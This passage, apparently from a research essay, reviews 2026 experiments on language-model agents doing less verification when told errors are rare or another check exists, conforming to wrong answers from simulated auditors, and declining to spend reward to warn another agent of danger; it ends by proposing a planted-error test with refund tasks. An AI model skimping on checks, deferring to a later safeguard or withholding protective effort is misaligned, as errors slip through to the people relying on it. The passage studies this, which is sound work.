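The closest study is *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), in which a Claude model reviewed short financial briefs that another model had supposedly drafted. Each brief had nine figures that the reviewer could look up, and in 30% of the drafts one figure was wrong. When the reviewer's instructions gave the true error rate, it checked every figure and no errors got through. When they gave a rate of 3% instead, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained an error.

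The reviewer looked up lines less often, but it was no worse at judging what it read. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the figure. A warning to treat the 3% as unverified didn't help, because most reviewers noted that the figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

An agent could reason the same way about a gate and see little value in checking order numbers that a program also verifies. However, Lijo tested trust in a draft's author, not the presence of a later check. The instructions also set a price for each look-up and each missed error, and at a 3% error rate a full check would have cost more than it saved, so the reviewer was following its instructions sensibly based on false information.

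Two other experiments suggest that models differ in how they respond to social pressure and costs. In Shehata and Li's *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), simulated auditors endorsed a wrong answer. With two auditors, GPT-5.4's accuracy on one set of tasks fell from 100% to 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never conformed. The experiment measures conformity to a wrong opinion, whereas a silent gate gives the model no opinion to conform to.

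In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), agents could give up some of their own reward to discover a danger facing another agent. When the amount they had to give up rose from 0.15 to 0.40 points, the share of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol did so fell from 98.9% to 4.4%. In a related test, Claude Fable 5 nearly always gave up the reward, even when it understood that this would leave it worse off. Models can therefore make a useful effort less often when it requires them to give up more reward, but not all models do.

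A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could plant errors in a set of refund tasks, tell half the agents that a gate verifies every request, and count how many errors each group notices before sending a request. They should switch the gate off for both groups so that only the agents' expectations differ. An agent can also learn about a gate from its rejections, so a second version could show some agents several blocked requests before the test begins.
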